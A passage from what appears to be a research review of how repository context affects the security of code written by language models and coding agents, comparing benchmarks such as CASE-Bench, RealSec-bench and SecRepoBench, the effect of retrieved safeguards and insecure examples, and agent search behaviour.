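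With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 91% to 100% in the secure version and from 42% to 68% in the insecure one. This is a large improvement from a single sentence, in line with the effect of the reminder that Wu and colleagues gave their agents. Still, about a third of its outputs failed in the insecure version, while none failed on the same tasks in the secure version.

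In the backend experiment, the warning against copying bugs reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code for all three agents, compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, but it also reduced the benefit from secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have copied less overall, without getting better at telling which code was safe to copy. The warning could therefore reduce security somewhat in a well-maintained codebase, but it would probably improve security in one with many old vulnerabilities.

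### How far the results agree

CASE-Bench and the ETH Zurich study agree that insecure code in the context makes new code less secure, and that safe code helps. Yu and colleagues found a 6.3-point effect when they added one insecure example and left the safeguard in place. Sun and colleagues found a much larger average effect, 35.4 points, but they compared a repository whose similar code was secure with one where it was insecure, so a bad example replaced a good one. They also chose only vulnerabilities with a close counterpart elsewhere in the repository. Software found such a counterpart for 253 of the 804 candidates, so the 35-point gap should not be applied to repository work in general.

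The two studies have complementary weaknesses. CASE-Bench used only naturally occurring insecure examples, but its models are older and could not run their own searches. The ETH Zurich study used recent agents, but one version of each pair of repositories was handwritten.

Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code leads agents back to the vulnerable design. Sun and colleagues show that it can do so when the gap and the specification stay the same. It is less clear whether existing code explains the differences between task sizes in LSCBench, because the specifications there changed too.

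*SoK* (2025), a survey of AI coding security with its own experiments, found a much weaker effect. The researchers showed six models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, a real C or C++ function in either its vulnerable or its patched form, then asked for a function that solved a different problem in the same style. A language model judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness as the vulnerable form. It found the weakness in 45.4% of functions written after a patched example and 48.7% of those written after a vulnerable one. The rate rose for all six models, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but no increase was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that modern models resist learning vulnerabilities from a single example.

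Most of this fits the ETH Zurich finding that bad code does little harm when its weakness doesn't apply to the new task. But the survey's researchers also tried prompts that told models to reuse exactly the same patterns, and the results were similar, which is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Errors by the judge may be one reason, since many mistakes could hide a moderate effect. In a separate test in the same survey, language models were poor at telling vulnerable C and C++ functions from safe ones, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.61 to 0.66. The ETH Zurich study ran an attack instead of using a judge.

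A model's context can also include code that is no longer in the repository. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, tested editor features that suggest a programmer's next change based partly on recent edits. In one test, they typed a password or similar secret into a program and then deleted it. A later suggestion contained the secret in 36 of 40 trials across four editors, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Most of their other tests lack a comparison with a clean editing history, so they can't show how much insecure code the models would have suggested anyway. The deleted-secret test provides stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce the secret without having seen it.

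### Selecting code for its safeguards

Yu and colleagues tested two methods that look for safeguards directly. The first begins with the untrusted values that reach the gap and the dangerous operations that depend on the gap's result, then looks for paths of up to two hops from the values to the operations. On each path it collects the guards, meaning the conditions that decide whether the program continues. In web applications it also connects each page to the forms that send data to it. The model receives the shortest paths first, each with its guards. If the method finds no path, it adds nothing to the file.

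CodeGuarder, the second method, combines ordinary retrieval with security advice drawn from public vulnerability databases. Yu and colleagues rebuilt its collection of advice to exclude the vulnerabilities in their benchmark. The path-tracing tool also had no information about the vulnerability being tested.

| Added to the file | Mean tokens added | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Working but exploitable (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
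|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 56.9 | 12.6 | 44.3 | 22 |
| General security reminder | almost none | 55.1 | 13.9 | 41.2 | 25 |
| CodeGuarder | 7,500 | 58.8 | 16.8 | 42.0 | 29 |
| Traced paths and guards | 4,100 | 61.2 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 30 |
| Reference context | 2,700 | 62.3 | 24.8 | 37.5 | 40 |

Path tracing raised the secure pass rate by 5.5 points over the file alone, which is 45% of the 12.2-point gain from the experts' reference context. This improvement was statistically significant. CodeGuarder's 4.2-point gain was not significant, and it was only half a point more than that of the best ordinary method, the selection made by Claude Code. Neither path tracing nor CodeGuarder was significantly better than the general reminder, which added 1.3 points. The reminder also lowered the functional pass rate, because some of the resulting code rejected harmless input.

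Most of the improvement from path tracing came from the guards. On the three models used for the edits, the traced paths raised the secure pass rate by 6.0 points with their guards and by only 1.2 points without them. Showing a model where dangerous data goes apparently helps little unless it is also shown the project's safeguards.

CodeGuarder and path tracing suit different weaknesses. On the 65 memory-safety tasks, CodeGuarder reached a secure pass rate of 21.8%, path tracing 19.9% and the best ordinary method 21.4%, all above the 16.2% for the file alone. General advice works here because a length check is much the same in every project. On the 25 access-control tasks, CodeGuarder reached only 3.1%, barely above the 2.0% for the file alone, while path tracing reached 9.3%. A public database can include advice to check permissions, but not the name of the permission that a particular hospital's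 software requires. Even with the reference context, more than 80% of the outputs on access-control tasks failed.

Ordinary search tends to miss such rules because it looks for code that resembles the task. When the task is to write a page that edits a record, search is more likely to find other pages that edit records, including those with no permission check, than a central list of permissions.

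### Finding the protection and applying it

OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, had a vulnerability of this kind (CVE-2022-2732). Any logged-in user could amend a patient's record because the page that saved amendments didn't check for the right permission. In the version given to the models, that permission appeared only in another file, in a check that controlled whether part of the patient summary was shown. The vulnerable file contained a check for a different permission, and similar pages contained none.

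Each method produced 18 attempts at the missing code, three from each model. With the file alone, none was secure. Claude Code selected the file with the right permission but placed it after the unprotected pages, and three attempts were secure. With CodeGuarder's advice, one attempt succeeded. Most of the others either checked only that the user had logged in, which the attacker had, or required administrator rights, which shut out the doctors who needed the page. Path tracing followed the request from the form to the database, found the right permission, and led to six secure attempts.

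The reference context led to 12. In four of the other six, the code checked the correct permission only after processing the request, which was too late to stop the attack.

Yu and colleagues found the same kind of failure across the benchmark. They used software to label the likely reasons why working code was exploitable, and compared the eleven ordinary methods with the two security-aware ones:

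| Failure, per 100 outputs | Ordinary methods | Security-aware methods |
|---|---|---|
| No sufficient safeguard in the context | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Safeguard present but unused | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Safeguard used, but the attack still worked | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Code resembled an insecure example | 9.0 | 3.8 |

With security-aware methods, fewer failures came from missing safeguards or insecure examples, but unused and misused safeguards together rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per 100 outputs. Two other categories changed little. One output can have several of these labels. The overall rate of working but exploitable code fell only from 44.9% to 42.6%, so better selection changed the reasons for failure more than the number of failures.

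Some of this shift was inevitable, because a model can ignore or misuse a safeguard only if the safeguard is in its context, and supplying more safeguards gives it more chances to do either. The figures are therefore not evidence that models apply safeguards less well when they see more of them. But they do mean that even a perfect search tool would leave much of the problem unsolved. The reference context was close to what such a tool would retrieve, and 60% of the working code written with it was still exploitable.

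Code can also be exploitable because a correct check is in the wrong place. On tasks whose historical fix also changed other files, 14% of the outputs that worked but were exploitable checked their own input but then used an unchecked value from a file that was still vulnerable.

The agents in the ETH Zurich study often had the security knowledge they needed but did not use it while writing code. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable outputs from GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 64% to 76% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the vulnerability in 11.8% of its vulnerable outputs and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

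In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 75% to 79% of cases, it said it had followed another part of the repository, which had a similar vulnerability. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but here it matches what happened when the researchers changed that code.

Reviewing the code after writing it might therefore catch many copied vulnerabilities with little extra work. Sun and colleagues recommend this step but did not test whether agents would fix what they found. They also put the question only to agents that had written vulnerable code, so we don't know how often the question would lead an agent to try to fix code that was already safe.

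## How the distance to the security-relevant code affects results

Models do badly when a protection depends on a rule that exists only in the project, and these are the tasks where including the rule in the prompt helps most. The number of steps between untrusted input and the dangerous operation is a much weaker predictor of security. On a Java benchmark that sorts tasks by this number, models wrote working code less often when the path had at least one step, but the code that worked was about as secure as on tasks with no steps.

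### Counting steps in Java programs

In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 105 Java tasks by the length of the path that untrusted data takes. More than half of the tasks concern log injection. For example, a server might record the name of everyone who fails to log in. If it writes the name to its log unchanged, an attacker can submit a name containing a line break followed by a fake log entry. Sometimes the function that receives the name also logs it, but in other programs the name passes through several functions first, and whoever writes the last one can't see that the name came from an outsider.

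Wang and colleagues count both function calls and variable assignments as hops. A path with several hops can therefore stay inside one function, so their count only loosely measures how much of the repository is involved. By this count, 35.2% of the tasks have no hops and 21.0% have more than three. The longest path has 34 hops.

The tasks come from 30 popular open-source projects. The team ran CodeQL on 532 repositories, which produced over 20,000 alarms, and kept only functions that compiled and had unit tests. GPT-4.1 and two security engineers then removed the false alarms. For each task, the model receives the function's signature, a description that doesn't hint at the vulnerability, and one worked example showing the output format. In the basic setting, it sees no other code from the project.

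The project's unit tests check whether the function works, and CodeQL scans it for vulnerabilities. A panel of language models reviews each alarm, and a final model decides whether it is real. In a test on 89 alarms that people had already reviewed, 45% were real. The models kept 98% of the real alarms, and 82% of the alarms they kept were real. But the models review only code that CodeQL flagged, so they can't catch a vulnerability that it missed.

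### Longer paths and broken code

Five models from 2024 and 2025 attempted the tasks: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-235B. The table pools their first attempts, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Hops | Tasks | Outputs | Working | Working and secure | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
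| None | 37 | 185 | 43 | 16 | 23.2% | 8.6% | 37% |
| One | 25 | 125 | 6 | 3 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 50% |
| Two | 14 | 70 | 9 | 4 | 12.9% | 5.7% | 44% |
| Three or more | 29 | 145 | 10 | 4 | 6.9% | 2.8% | 40% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, the secure pass rate is highest with no hops, but the whole difference comes from code that didn't work. All five models wrote working code less often when there was at least one hop, and their combined functional pass rate fell from 23% to 7%. Of the code that worked, 37% was secure with no hops and 44% with one or more. The 44% is based on only 25 outputs, so it isn't evidence that longer paths help. Wang and colleagues conclude that models generally do best with no hops and have a limited ability to keep track of security over long paths, but nothing in these results suggests that longer paths make working code less secure.

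Functions that exchange data with other functions are probably harder to get working because they have to use names and types that the model can't see in the basic setting.

For a single model, the numbers are too small to show a trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working, secure code for 3 of the 37 tasks with no hops, none of the 25 with one hop, 1 of the 14 with two and 1 of the 29 with three or more. The 95% intervals for these rates, roughly 3–21%, 0–13%, 1–31% and 1–17%, all overlap. The paper describes a recovery at two hops, which for this model consists of one task.

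The paper's appendix text gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet much higher secure pass rates than the counts used here imply, at 16.22% with no hops and 21.43% with two. Those rates would mean 6 of 37 tasks and 3 of 14, but they can't be right because the model succeeded on only 5 tasks in the whole benchmark. The counts used here do add up to 5. The main text seems to divide by all 105 tasks instead of by the number in each group. For instance, it gives Qwen3-235B a rate of 1.9% at two hops, although the model's two successes there are 14.3% of the two-hop tasks.

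The mix of weaknesses could explain even the higher secure pass rate of tasks with no hops. Five tasks concern code quality, such as arithmetic that silently cuts a large number down to fit a smaller type. They produced 13 of the 27 secure outputs in the experiment. A flaw like this is contained in a single statement, so all five tasks probably have no hops. If so, excluding them would leave 3 secure functions in 160 attempts (2%) with no hops and 11 in 340 (3%) with one or more, and tasks with no hops would no longer have an advantage.

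Differences between types of weakness were far larger. Of the working functions, 13 of 21 were secure on tasks about injection and path traversal, compared with none of 23 on tasks about cryptography and web security. For some of those 23, a secure function may not have been able to pass the unit tests. If a test compares a function's result with the output of an outdated algorithm, a function that uses a modern algorithm will fail. The tasks come from CodeQL alarms rather than repaired vulnerabilities, so there is no historical fix to prove that a secure function can pass.

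### Retrieved code and security guidelines

Wang and colleagues also tried adding retrieved code and security guidelines to the prompt. Two of their three retrieval methods look for similar functions, either by shared words (BM25) or by comparing numerical representations of the code. The third uses CodeQL to find the functions on the vulnerability's path. The guidelines are five general rules, such as validating all input and using well-tested cryptographic libraries. Each row covers 525 outputs.

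| Added to the prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | 27 | 40% |
| Similar code, by shared words | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| Similar code, by numerical representation | 94 | 29 | 31% |
| Code on the vulnerable path | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| Security guidelines | 65 | 30 | 46% |
| Guidelines and retrieved code | 73 | 23 | 32% |

Searching by shared words produced 32 more working functions but only 6 more secure ones. CASE-Bench, which tests security with real attacks, showed the same pattern.

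The poor result for code on the vulnerable path seems to contradict CASE-Bench, where tracing such paths worked better than any ordinary method. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow focus on the path leaves out the helper functions and class definitions that a program needs to compile, which could explain why so few additional functions worked. Another reason, which may matter more for security, is that these paths come from unrepaired code, so they show the model how data reaches the dangerous operation but probably not how to stop it. In CASE-Bench, too, traced paths helped little once the researchers had removed the project's checks from them.

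The guidelines added three secure outputs, which is well within chance. According to the paper's abstract, the guidelines often led to code that didn't compile. In the results, the loss of working code is almost entirely due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose working functions fell from 17 to 10, while the total for the other four models rose from 51 to 55.

More attempts didn't help much either. When Wang and colleagues gave each model five tries per task and counted the task as solved if any succeeded, the functional pass rate rose from 13.0% to 15.6% and the secure pass rate from 5.1% to 6.9%. Five tries should have helped more if the failures were mostly bad luck. It seems more likely that the models lacked either information about the project or a tendency to defend against the attack.

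### The kind of knowledge a protection needs

CASE-Bench sorts its tasks by the kind of knowledge that a secure solution needs, not by hops. Yu and colleagues report how much three kinds of context improved the secure pass rate over the file alone in each group:

| Knowledge needed | Tasks | Best ordinary method | Traced paths and guards | Reference context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language feature | 41 | +2.0 points | +1.8 | +3.8 |
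| Project function | 67 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +14.8 |
| Project-specific rule | 37 | +0.8 | +7.4 | +17.0 |

The reference context adds the relevant knowledge from distant code to the prompt and changes nothing else about the task. It helped little where general knowledge was enough, and about four times as much where the protection depended on the project's own functions or rules. This is the best evidence that models write some insecure code because they lack knowledge of the project.

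The best ordinary method, in which Claude Code selected the passages, sometimes found a useful project function but hardly ever a rule. A gain of 0.8 points is about 5 of the 666 outputs in that group. A function that opens files safely tends to appear near other code that opens files, so a search for similar code is more likely to find it than to find a central permission list.

Even on tasks that need only general knowledge, the models left out a general defence in roughly a fifth of their outputs with the eleven ordinary methods. Giving them more repository code can't help much with this, because they already had the information they needed.

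Yu and colleagues report only the improvements for these three groups, so readers can't check directly whether models start from a lower secure pass rate when the knowledge is farther away. The results by type of weakness provide indirect evidence, because nearly all of the access-control tasks need a project-specific rule and most memory-safety tasks don't.

| Weakness | Tasks | File alone | Best ordinary method | Traced paths and guards | Reference context |
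|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 65 | 16.2% | 21.4% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Injection | 42 | 13.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 28.0% |
| Access control | 25 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 17.6% |
| Other | 13 | 12.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 20.9% |

With the file alone, the models solved access-control tasks securely about 9 times in 450 attempts. With the reference context, they succeeded about 79 times, slightly above their rate for memory safety with the file alone. The gap between access control and memory safety narrowed from 14 percentage points to 9. Distance to the security-relevant code therefore seems to explain a good part of the difficulty of access control, but not all of it.

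Without functional pass rates for each group, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from broken code. The groups also differ in language and source project. Twenty-five tasks is a small sample, and Yu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Even so, a ninefold increase on the same 25 tasks is hard to explain by chance.

### Two words in OpenEMR

One example of the kind of fact a model is missing is the name of the permission that an OpenEMR page should have checked before saving amendments. OpenEMR identifies a permission by a pair of words, in this case `patients` and `amendment`. The historical fix makes the page check for that permission before it does anything else and turn away users who lack it.

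The file already contains a misleading check for `patients` and `trans`, which the page uses only to decide whether to show the form as read-only. The correct pair appears only in `demographics.php`.

A model given only the amendments page could reasonably infer that the page probably needs a permission check, and it could copy the form of the call from the check lower in the file. But it would have to guess the second word of the call, and the word shown in the file is the wrong one for this page.

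This task had no secure attempts with the file alone and 12 with the reference context, which makes it one of the clearest examples of code that depends on the rest of the repository. A count of hops would probably still place it among the easiest tasks. The page receives the request and saves the amendment itself, so the data passes through little other code, but the rule is in a file with a different purpose.

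Hop counts were developed for weaknesses in which bad data flows to a dangerous place in the code, and they suit log injection and buffer overflows. The OpenEMR weakness depends instead on who submits an amendment, because the attacker's amendment contains only ordinary data.

### Testing a rule that the model can't see

It may seem unfair to fail a model for breaking a rule it wasn't shown. This concern applies to the 99 CASE-Bench tasks that need code from elsewhere in the repository, and more strongly to the 8 whose protection can't be inferred even from that code.

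The test is a fair measure of risk, because an attacker can exploit a missing permission check regardless of why it is missing. A company that lets a model edit files without showing it the permission rules will get the vulnerable page, so the low score is a correct warning. The test is a much less fair measure of the model's skill, since a newly hired programmer given the same file and request would probably get the permission wrong too.

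A person who was unsure which permission applies could ask a colleague, or leave a note saying that someone should check. CASE-Bench grades only the code, so a model gets no credit for doing either. A model that guessed silently would get the same score as one that warned the user about its guess, although the second is safer to work with.

The objection that the tasks are unfair is weakest when the model has the rule in its prompt and still fails, as happened in most attempts at access-control tasks with the reference context. Unfairness also can't explain how the methods rank, because Yu and colleagues found that none of the rankings changed when they dropped the tasks whose protection couldn't be inferred.

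A coding agent should be held to a higher standard because it can open any file in the repository and find rules that the request doesn't mention. The near-total failure of the agents in LSCBench on unstated rules is therefore harder to excuse, at least where the rest of the project contained a clue. If nothing in the project points to a rule, the agent can't find it by searching, and a benchmark that includes it is testing whether the model happens to guess what the developers wanted.

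These cases are best reported separately, which the annotations in CASE-Bench make possible. RealSec-bench has no such annotations. It gave models only a description and a signature, so some of their failures were surely due to the prompt.

### Finding vulnerabilities across functions

To write secure code, a model has to realise that a danger exists, find the relevant code, understand it and then write something that works. In studies of vulnerability detection, the model judges whether existing code is vulnerable instead of writing its own, which makes it easier to see whether code from outside the function improves its judgement.

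Evidence from outside the function was necessary for 99 of the 138 vulnerable functions that Li and colleagues sampled. In 60% of these cases, the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one called. In 19% it was a check in a caller, in 13% a type definition or global constant, and in 8% an earlier step in the flow of data. Tracing only where the data came from would therefore miss most of this evidence. A single model, Claude Opus 4.8, made these judgements after reading a summary of each defect, and human reviewers might judge differently.

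Models do poorly on a strict test when they see only the function. Li and colleagues showed models the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same function separately, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 27.3%, and GPT-5.5, which called most functions vulnerable, on 15.2%. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters reached 37.8% after the team trained it to query a map of the program for callers, callees and data flows. The training also taught the model what to look for. Access to the map alone can't explain its result, because an existing agent that could also look up callers and callees succeeded on only 5.1% of pairs.

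Simply adding the surrounding code can make detection worse. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, a second study from the same group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two older and much smaller models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, to recognise vulnerable functions in three collections of C and C++ code. When they added callers, callees and global variables to the input, accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. UniXcoder, for example, went from 56.7% to 54.2% on one collection where guessing would give 50%.

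These models can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the extra code had to fit into whatever space the function left, whereas a 2026 model can fit a large part of a repository. Selecting the context and training a larger model to reason about it raised accuracy on the same collection to 67.8%. The selected context helped strong code models only when they were also trained to reason about it.

Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, looked for logic flaws in 35 C and C++ projects, each with one known flaw in access control or in protecting information. One was in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. A public function that sets how long to wait for a reply did not reject users with read-only access, so they could set the time to zero and disrupt the service (CVE-2020-10701). Every line of the function looks correct,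 and the evidence of the flaw is in the neighbouring functions, which do reject such users.

The system first picks out functions that seem relevant to security. It then shows the model each function along with two kinds of context. One is nearby code, such as the functions it calls and the constants it uses. The other is a summary of the whole project, which describes who uses the software, what needs protecting and where untrusted users can reach it. The table gives the number of flaws that each model found in at least one of three runs:

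| Shown to the model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The function alone | 9 | 8 |
| The function and nearby code | 11 | 8 |
| The function and the project summary | 13 | 9 |
| The function and both kinds of context | 20 | 14 |

Neither kind of context was enough by itself. With both, Claude Opus 4.7 found 12 flaws that it had missed with the function alone, but it missed one that it had found before. The model needs information about both what the program is supposed to protect and what the code does. For instance, it found the libvirt flaw only when it had the project summary.

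False alarms didn't increase with context. Claude Opus 4.7 raised an average of 1,732 per run with both kinds of context and 2,009 with the function alone. It still raised about 87 false alarms for every flaw it found. Some may be real vulnerabilities that nobody has recorded, but a developer would have to read through them to find out.

Claude Opus 4.7 found only 5 of the 35 flaws when it worked as an agent that could explore each repository freely, so the amount of code available was not the deciding factor. Armillotta and colleagues attribute the difference between the agent and their system to how their system selects and organises the evidence, and the results without one kind of context support this explanation.

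### From finding to writing

Detection results overstate how much a programmer needs to know about distant code. A detector has to decide whether a missing check is a real problem, which may depend on what every caller does. Someone writing the function can add the check without knowing what the callers do. For example, routinely checking bounds would have made the PJSIP function safe. So although 99 of the 138 functions need outside evidence for detection, a model would not need such evidence to write all 99 securely.

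*AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) describes a bug in the font library FreeType (CVE-2014-9659) in which the fix and the dangerous memory read are three calls apart, in different files. A detector that examines only the repaired function misses the read. Even at that distance, a programmer writing the function could avoid the bug without knowing exactly where its numbers are used, but would need to realise that some later code might trust them.

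Detection results can also overstate how securely models write code. A model in a detection test is told to look for vulnerabilities, whereas the models in RealSec-bench and CASE-Bench normally got no such hint. When asked, the coding agents tested at ETH Zurich could often identify a vulnerability in code they had written without a warning. A model may therefore be able to analyze a distant safeguard correctly but still fail to account for it when writing code.

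Detection studies and code-writing studies are most closely related on access control. An extra length check is usually harmless, but the wrong permission check either leaves the vulnerability in place or locks out people who should have access, so both the detector and the programmer have to find out what the project's rule is. This fits the results on selected repository knowledge, which helped most with rules of this kind in CASE-Bench and also helped a great deal in the detection study by Armillotta and colleagues, even though the languages, models and tasks were different. The connection is much weaker for memory safety, where a model's poor score at detecting distant bugs is little evidence of whether it would have written them.

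## Coding agents that search the repository themselves

Agents with free access to a repository write much more working code than the same models do from a fixed prompt, but a similar share of that code is exploitable. The secure pass rate rose a lot on SecRepoBench but barely changed on CASE-Bench.

An agent's results depend on both the model and the program that gives it tools, so most figures below are for a particular combination of the two.

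### The same gaps with and without tools

Shen and colleagues ran seven models from 2025 on SecRepoBench with and without tools. They tested 15 pairings of these models with the agent programs OpenHands, Aider and Claude Code. The agents could open any file but could not search the web. The prompts never mentioned security.

| Model | Tools | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
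|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 54.1% | 39.3% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Aider | 69.5% | 50.6% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 79.6% | 51.3% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 52.2% | 31.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 74.5% | 50.3% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands | 73.9% | 43.7% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Aider | 56.6% | 45.6% | 81% |
| o3 | None | 47.5% | 32.4% | 68% |
| o3 | OpenHands | 76.4% | 53.5% | 70% |
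| Average of 15 pairings | None | 47.5% | 30.4% | 64% |
| Average of 15 pairings | Agent | 65.9% | 44.1% | 67% |

Both pass rates rose in all 15 pairings, by an average of 18.3 points for working code and 13.7 points for code that was also secure. About three quarters of the additional working code was secure, slightly more than the 64% of working code that was secure without tools, but the rest added four to five exploitable programs per 100 tasks.

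Shen and colleagues conclude that agents improve correctness more than security, partly because the share of outputs that resist the attack, whether or not they work, rose by only 14.5 points. But that measure counts some of the broken code written by models without tools as secure. The share of working code that is secure showed no consistent change, rising in nine pairings, falling in three and changing by less than a point in the other three. All three falls were with OpenHands, and the largest was GPT-5's, from 73% to 64%. With 318 tasks, chance could produce a drop nearly that large. The tasks that GPT-5 could solve only with tools may also have been harder to solve securely.

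The 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Aider came from very cautious code. In the logs, the model initialized memory, adjusted array sizes and checked for reads past the end of a buffer. Some of these changes were unnecessary, and 21% of its outputs did not compile. As a result, its functional pass rate was only 4.4 points higher than without tools.

Even the best pairing, o3 with OpenHands, often failed to look up what it needed. In 27 tasks its code did not compile, most often because it used a variable, structure member or macro that did not exist. When its code worked but was exploitable, the most common cause was a missing check, and the second most common was an incorrect one. In the Hunspell task, o3 could now read all the code that used the index but still left out the length check.

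### What the agents looked for

Yu and colleagues recorded what agents read while working on the 145 tasks in CASE-Bench. They ran three agents three times on each task, for 1,305 runs, and compared each agent with the best ordinary retrieval method for the same model. "Safeguard seen" is the share of runs, or of retrieved contexts, that included the safeguard.

| Setup | Model | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code | Safeguard seen | Cost per task |
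|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best retrieval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 27% | 22% | $0.09 |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 16.6% | 24% | 29% | $1.08 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 18.4% | 25% | 36% | $1.41 |
| Best retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 17.0% | 25% | 19% | $0.05 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 16.1% | 23% | 27% | $0.91 |

The agents' functional pass rate rose by 2.7 to 7.1 points, while their secure pass rate changed by between -1.3 and +0.5 points. Nearly all of the additional working code was therefore exploitable. The share of working code that was secure fell by two or three points in each comparison, which is too little to show that agents write less secure code.

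The agents read 127,000 to 204,000 tokens of repository code per run, but saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks whose repository had an insecure example, they saw such an example in 43% to 51% of runs.

Their searches help explain this. About 71% of the queries named something related to what the program does, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. These counts were based on wording, so a query for a project's permission function would fall in the first group if the function's name had no security term. When the researchers counted queries by purpose instead, the security share was still only 13%.

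### Seeing a safeguard and using it

About 27% of the runs that saw the safeguard produced working, secure code, roughly twice the 12.7% rate for runs that never saw it. Among the runs that saw it, the rate was 34.5% for those that used it and 15.8% for the 41% that did not. Comparing only the runs that used the safeguard with those that never saw it therefore exaggerates the benefit of seeing it.

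Even this difference is an association, since the researchers did not decide which runs would see the safeguard. A safeguard with an obvious name in the next file is easier to find and probably also easier to apply, so runs that saw the safeguard could have been secure more often for that reason. Yu and colleagues' statistical model accounts for some tasks and projects being easier than others, and the odds of a secure result were still 2.4 times as high in runs that saw the safeguard.

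But two runs on the same task can also differ in whether the agent realizes, for example, that a page needs a permission check. An agent that realizes this may search for the right function, and it is more likely to write secure code even if the search fails. In 81% of the runs where the agent saw the safeguard, it did so before it first edited the gap, and the association was nearly as strong for these runs. This makes it unlikely that agents mostly wrote secure code first and came across the safeguard later, but they may already have had the protection in mind when they searched.

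Seeing a safeguard probably helps somewhat, because removing safeguards from a fixed prompt made models' code less secure in the controlled experiments. To measure the effect for agents, researchers could show agents the safeguard in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

The figures may also explain why free search added so little. Claude Code saw the safeguard in 36% of runs, while retrieval included it in 22% of the contexts it produced for the same model. Suppose seeing the safeguard caused the full 14-point rise in the chance of secure code, from about 13% to 27%. The additional sightings would then add only about two points to the secure pass rate, which the experiment could easily miss. If Claude Code had seen the safeguard in every run, the secure pass rate would rise from 17% to about 27% under the same assumption, and most of the code would still fail.

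Seeing an insecure example was instead associated with less secure code. On tasks where the repository contained one, 61.6% of the runs that saw it produced working but exploitable code, compared with 48.4% of the runs that did not. The same doubts about causation apply, although experiments in the ETH Zurich study that changed the repository found that agents do copy insecure code.

### One agent, two different gains

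Both studies tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its functional pass rate was almost the same in each, 74.5% on SecRepoBench and 74.0% on CASE-Bench. Its secure pass rate was 19.2 points higher than that of the model without tools on SecRepoBench, but only 0.5 points higher on CASE-Bench.

SecRepoBench's weaker baseline explains part of this. Its model without tools saw one function and five others that shared words with it. On CASE-Bench, the model without tools saw the whole file plus up to 8,000 tokens that Claude Code had already selected from the repository, so an agent had less to add. The researchers also picked the retrieval method with the best secure pass rate out of eleven, which favors a method that scored well by chance. In the main CASE-Bench experiment, Claude Code's selection beat searching by shared words by about five points. The agents might have looked about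 five points better against a baseline that used the simpler search, which is a real difference but much less than 19 points.

The types of weakness also differ. SecRepoBench consists of crashes in C and C++ programs, where getting the types and sizes right can make code both work and resist the attack, so an agent that looks up an array's length may fix both problems at once. More than half of the CASE-Bench tasks involve injection, access control or other weaknesses, and a page can save a record correctly without checking who sent it. The difference in weaknesses is a plausible reason for the smaller gain, but the benchmarks must differ in other ways too, because even on CASE-Bench's memory-safety tasks, models without tools wrote working, secure code at most about a quarter of the time, well below GPT-5's rate on SecRepoBench.

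CASE-Bench also stopped each agent after 50 steps or $2 of spending. Between 5% and 11% of runs reached one of these limits, and excluding those runs changed the secure pass rate by at most 0.7 points, so the limits probably matter little. The agents could edit only the gap, so they couldn't add a shared validator elsewhere. But nearly every task has a known secure solution that fits inside the gap, and SecRepoBench also has agents fill a single gap.

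The baseline is the easiest of these explanations to test. Running the same agents and both kinds of retrieval on one set of tasks would show how much of SecRepoBench's gain comes from searching the repository and how much comes from the comparison with a poor prompt.

### Adding a whole feature

Programmers usually ask an agent for a feature rather than the missing lines of a function. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 such tasks from 100 Python projects. (Vibe coding means describing software in plain language and accepting the agent's code with little review.) The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the official solutions average 175 lines in 1.8 files.

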